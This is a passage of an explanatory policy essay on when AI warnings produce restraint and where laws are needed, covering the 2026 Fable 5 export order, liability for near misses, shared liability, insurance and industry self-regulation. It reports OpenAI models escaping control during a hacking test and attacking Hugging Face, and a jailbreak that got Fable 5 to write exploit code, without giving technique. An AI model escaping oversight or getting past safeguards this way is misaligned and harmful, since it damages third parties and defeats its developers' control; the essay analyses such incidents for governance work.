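If using AI reveals its faults, each company would prefer that another try it first. In the earlier case, a company can remove a flawed system but can discover the flaw only through use. With a 20% chance of a flaw, a company that adopts immediately expects to gain 6. A company that waits for another to adopt expects to gain 8, because it can copy the first company if no flaw appears. If both wait, neither learns whether the system is flawed, and both gain nothing.

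With a 10% chance of a flaw, going first would be worth 13 and following only 9, so both companies would start immediately. An alarm that doubled the perceived chance of a flaw would make each want to go second. This restraint would last only until someone else reported good results, and it would depend on early adopters honestly reporting bad ones.

Competition weakens this motive to wait. If the second company to adopt lost more than 2 to its rival, both would prefer to go first even with a 20% chance of a flaw. Similarly, frightened developers keep racing when each fears coming second. Widespread adoption can also give false reassurance. If a hundred firms bought a system because they saw others buying it, their purchases would be little evidence that anyone had checked its safety.

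### One incident, two readings

A company about to give an AI agent access to its computers might read about the attack on Hugging Face. If its manager thinks the fault can be fixed, because OpenAI could extend its existing monitoring to the kind of test involved, the manager might expect a safer version soon. That is a reason to wait if an accident in the meantime would be irreversible. But the manager may go ahead if the supplier can update the agent later or announces that it has already solved the problem.

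Another manager concludes that capable AI will always escape control and that disaster is unavoidable. Suppose that the disaster would cost the company 1,000 and has a probability *p* whatever the company does, while using the agent would earn 10. The expected results are:

using the agent: 10 − 1,000 · *p*

refusing it: −1,000 · *p*

The agent is worth 10 however high *p* is. This manager is much more frightened than the first but has no selfish reason to refuse the agent, and little reason to invest in a future that may not come. Both managers might buy the agent, the first because the problem seems solved and the second because it seems hopeless.

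Developers could divide in the same way. A developer that sees a fixable fault will pause, fix it and resume, as OpenAI did within weeks. Another that thinks somebody is bound to build dangerous AI may decide it might as well be first.

A manager who thinks the danger is serious but precautions would work has the best reason to pull back, for example by keeping an AI agent away from customer records. Kerwin's experiment in Malawi suggests that some fatalistic people would take more care if they learned that the risk was lower than they feared. Those people could protect themselves by changing their own behaviour, but an AI user who stops being fatalistic about a global catastrophe still can't prevent one alone.

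## Where mandates remain necessary

Even people who fully believe a warning may not act on it, because any of the five premises behind voluntary restraint can fail. When one does, a law can sometimes make up for it.

### Matching the rule to the failure

Some rules leave companies far more freedom than others, so it makes sense to start with the least intrusive one that could work.

| Where alarm fails | Smallest rule that fits | When that rule is too weak |
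|---|---|---|
| Customers can't see the danger | Publish test results and report incidents | Companies test differently, so nobody can compare the results |
| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | Liability for that harm | The company can't pay, or victims can't trace the cause |
| Irreversible harm comes before any feedback | Outside testing before release or risky internal use | Tests can't rule out a catastrophe, so developers need a licence |
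| Competitors gain when one company holds back | The same minimum safeguards for every developer | Some competitors are beyond the law's reach |
| Alarm fades | Duties with no end date, and regular inspections | Legislators repeal the duties or stop paying for inspectors |

The power to order a shutdown is a backstop for when these rules fail, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

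Liability can lead users to avoid risky AI without any alarm. In the earlier example of private and external harm, only 5% of people abstained before the alarm, although 50% should have. If users had to compensate outsiders for the full 90,000 of harm, 50% would abstain before the alarm. If they could afford to pay only 30,000, 20% would abstain.

Where competition is the problem, alarm and mandates complement each other. In the example of two racing developers, a fine would have to exceed 35 to keep both to an agreement before the alarm. Afterwards it would only have to exceed 10, or 20 if the regulator caught half of the violations.

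Disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules and often the weakest, as the small effect of data-breach disclosure laws on identity theft suggests. It matters more for supporting the other rules, because courts and regulators can't respond to incidents they don't know about.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government imposed a much less targeted restriction. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and the company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls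 on 30 June and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it named the models it tested.

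The legal basis for the order was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

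Neither source of authority settles whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is an export if that access "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. But the same rules don't count sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from the program. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds.

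The procedure also drew criticism in Congress. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

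Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, attached conditions to the model's return, and Anthropic accepted them, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic announced several changes at the same time, though it is unclear which of them Lutnick had demanded:

- a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests
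- earlier government access to powerful new models and their safeguards, for testing before release
- prompt warnings to officials about serious ways around the safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant for other developers. Under the executive order of 2 June, sharing models with the government before release was supposed to be optional. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward.

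### Where Fable 5's users went

Some demand moved to other models, but it is hard to tell how much of that shift the order caused. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. GLM is a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | Total traffic (tokens) |
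|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 24 trillion |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 29 trillion |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 32 trillion |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 32 trillion |

Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have found users anyway. GLM gained more than twice the share that Anthropic lost, so much of its growth must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's traffic was about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, still higher than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 launched, so many customers evidently fell back on older Claude models. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models more easily than most businesses.

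Even a small shift matters if it moves use beyond the government's reach. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that people can run downloadable models on their own machines, which sidesteps any order to a developer. Four days after the order, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted to Gordon that companies and governments would now consider models from outside the United States, but Chinese models already led OpenRouter by then.

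### The law after the July incident

The June order covered access to released models. It could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because most of the activity in that attack came from an internal OpenAI research model.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

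A shutdown power would not have stopped the July attack either, unless someone had noticed it sooner. OpenAI traced the attack to its own model only after it had ended. To help in a similar case, the power would need to come with a duty to monitor internal models and report trouble quickly.

By September the proposals had grown more ambitious. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that lawmakers including Bernie Sanders went much further on 23 September, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

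These proposals would add to a patchwork of existing rules.

| Rule | What it asks of frontier developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Share models with the government before release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
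| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The state and European laws were written before the July incident and fit it badly. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability and injured nobody, so the company could reasonably doubt whether it had to report anything. A law meant to cover warning shots needs a broader definition of a critical incident.

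The EU law has stronger penalties than California's. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. California's fines stop at $1 million per violation. But the European duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The Senate's draft could leave a similar gap if it replaced state reporting laws without adding a reporting duty of its own.

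### Making developers pay for near misses

Liability would let developers choose their own safeguards while making them pay for harm to others. Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American negligence law is too narrow to do this. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car at all. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had run the usual tests, even if those tests were inadequate and the sensible choice was not to release the model. Weil wants strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers already do.

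Strict liability has a limit too. A company that would go bankrupt after causing $50 billion of harm loses no more if it causes $5 trillion, and nobody can sue over human extinction. Weil's solution is to charge developers extra when their systems do a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do harm *D*, the extra payment for each near miss should be

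*D* / *n*.

On average, the developer then pays for the whole catastrophe before it happens. The scheme can cover harm up to *n* · *M*, where *n* is the number of near misses per catastrophe and *M* is the most that a developer and its insurers can pay for one case. If *M* is $10 billion, the scheme can cover $10 trillion of harm with a thousand near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with ten.

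Weil's idea is the most direct way to make a warning shot a reason for restraint, but it depends on numbers nobody has. After the July incident, a court would have had to decide what catastrophe the break-in resembled and how many such break-ins to expect for each such catastrophe. As Carlsmith warned, more capable systems may give fewer warnings, so *n* could fall just as *D* rises. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

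American courts also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that these damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. If Hugging Face could prove losses of $5 million, OpenAI would probably pay less than $50 million in punitive damages, far less than a catastrophe could cost. Fines that Congress set in advance might avoid this limit.

Making companies pay large sums for near misses would also give them a reason not to look for them. Anthropic found its own cases by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure, and it might have searched less thoroughly if each case it found had cost a billion dollars. Penalties would have to be much higher for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

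Some harms are too indirect for any lawsuit. Suppose one company publishes a model that helps others catch up, and the leading company, afraid of losing its lead, rushes out a dangerous product. The victims could sue the leading company but not the one that published the model. Developers also gain too little from safety research that their competitors can use for free, so Weil recommends subsidies and prizes for it.

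### Sharing the bill and buying insurance

A disaster might cost far more than any one developer owns. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. If the damage came to $500 billion and the responsible company could pay $100 billion, the others would split the remaining $400 billion according to how risky each was. A formula could estimate that risk from a company's computing power use, model size and AI revenue. The US deposit insurer similarly charges riskier banks more.

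Competitors would then have reason to monitor each other and share safety tools, because any developer's accident could cost them money. They understand the technology better than most regulators, and there are few enough of them that this monitoring is practical. But a company might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay all it can before the others contribute, though he accepts exceptions for a company whose collapse would make the world less safe.

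The nuclear industry offers a precedent for shared liability. Since 1975, American law has required every reactor operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. AI developers would be harder to bind to such a scheme, because some are in China and others give their models away. Shared liability could also give every company a motive to help an accused developer deny responsibility, since they would all have to pay if a court found it liable. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme does nothing unless the law already makes somebody liable.

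Insurance could turn these distant liabilities into a yearly premium. An insurer that charged careless developers more, or refused to cover them, would act as a private inspector. Without such conditions, insurance can weaken restraint, as the simulation of firms deciding whether to adopt AI suggested. In late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A government could make insurance compulsory, but someone would first have to estimate the most harm each model might do.

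### Two industries that policed themselves

Industries sometimes respond to a disaster by setting up their own inspectors. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It set standards and sent teams to inspect and grade every plant. Company heads saw how their plants compared with everyone else's, and the industry's insurer took INPO's ratings into account. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next decade, though stricter federal rules were part of the reason.

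The chemical industry started a scheme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made its members promise to follow a set of safety and environmental codes. For more than a decade the association required no independent inspection, and it didn't expel members that broke the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. The program may have sheltered careless companies by giving them the same reputation as careful ones. The study used figures that federal law had required factories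 to publish since the late 1980s, so nobody could have made the comparison without a mandate.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that Responsible Care raised its members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation therefore worked better where companies already had a private reason to improve.

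INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. Its member companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. Most of them sold electricity in separate areas and had little to gain from a competitor's delay. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut plants down. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect, until the regulator shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

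Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely, and an incident at one has not hurt them all. OpenAI's share of business customers rose after its models attacked Hugging Face, and so did Anthropic's. The voluntary alliance that Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of others announced after the attack looks more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear operators' program, unless it adds outside inspections and a way to expel members.

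A narrower industry project may be more useful. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much extra ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique behind the June order would score low for extra ability. Such a scale could help officials decide when an order was worth the disruption, provided people outside the companies also did some of the scoring.

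### The case against mandates

Regulators make mistakes, and too much caution can cause deaths. Weil blames liability rules and detailed regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power, although it is about as safe as wind and solar and much safer than coal. A country that burns coal instead of building reactors may lose more lives than it saves. The Fable 5 order may have been a smaller mistake of the same kind, since it also took the model away from people who were using it to repair software. Such mistakes do less harm if orders expire unless officials renew them, come with published reasons and allow a quick appeal. The letter to Anthropic was not public until Bloomberg printed it.

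Slow rule-making is a different problem. Friedman's example is a law that applies only to models above a certain size, which becomes useless once smaller models are just as dangerous. Yet Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, and the agency responsible for pipelines issued its first orders within three weeks of the Colonial attack. Both already had legal powers they believed they could use. Passing the law is usually the slow part, so a law that lets an agency update its thresholds should stay useful longer than one that sets them permanently. But it also gives the agency more room to act arbitrarily.

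Companies might also move abroad. Weil regards this as a risk of any strong national rule, and proposes treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments. Rules that apply to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's do, give developers less reason to move, because they would still be covered unless they stopped selling there. Such rules don't solve the problem for models that anyone can download from abroad. They also don't address the opposite risk, which the June order created by giving foreign customers a reason to leave American developers.

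The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's safeguards with the White House before the June order. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so its motives are unclear. If officials can shut down a product by private letter, every company has a reason to complain about its competitors. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders spot an unjustified order. It would do less to address a subtler problem, which is that regulators depend on developers for expertise, staff time and even computing power, some of which Anthropic has now promised to provide.

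A weak safety rule can make AI products less safe than no rule would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist business that adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. If a law sets a low safety standard only for the specialist, the developer can cut its own spending, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. For example, a product that would have scored 7 for safety without the law might score only 6 under a law that requires the specialist to reach 6.

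The model supports better-placed rules over no rules. When the standard is high enough and applies to both companies, each can rely on the other to do its part, and both can end up better off. This is a reason not to regulate only the hospitals or banks that use AI while leaving frontier developers alone. The American bills that followed the July incident avoid this mistake because they target developers.

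### When disasters lead to laws

Governments do not always respond to a frightening event by passing a law. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when three things coincide: a problem that people can't ignore, a workable solution already prepared, and favourable politics. When a problem crosses borders, an international body that can bring countries together also helps.

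| Event | Harm to other countries | Who was ready to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | The US nuclear regulator | Stricter American rules and INPO, but no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A threat to everyone | The UN's environment programme | A treaty to phase out the chemicals, in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radioactive fallout across Europe | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Two treaties within five months |
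| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Slight | National testing institutes with few binding powers | American bills |

The response to Chernobyl shows how much preparation matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. The resulting treaties covered early warning and emergency help, which were much easier to agree on than limits on nuclear power would have been. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating, countries agreed only on a non-binding plan.

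Scientists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer, but manufacturers resisted controls for a decade. By the time countries signed the ozone treaty, the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes and had begun to support international limits. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a partly similar position, since both have called for a slowdown that would bind their competitors. But DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes, while nobody yet has a safe substitute for the most capable AI.

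The July incident's one clear advantage over these cases is that OpenAI identified its own models within days, whereas the Soviet government at first tried to hide Chernobyl. It does worse on the other conditions because the harm was slight, no international agency had a draft ready, and the American proposals range from an emergency switch to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Politicians of both parties have backed new powers, but Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

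Three Mile Island is the closest match, because it also did little measurable harm and led mainly to domestic changes. These are only a few famous cases, and the conditions for success are easy to pick out in hindsight, so we can't estimate the odds of an AI law from them. They do suggest allowing more time before judging. Congress passed its tougher limit on lead in toys about a year after the worst of the 2007 recalls, and Senate negotiators were working on their AI draft within two months of the July incident.

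Legislators could decide before the next warning shot who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, for how long, and with what right of appeal. In June the Commerce Department had to improvise these rules using a regulation about military intelligence.
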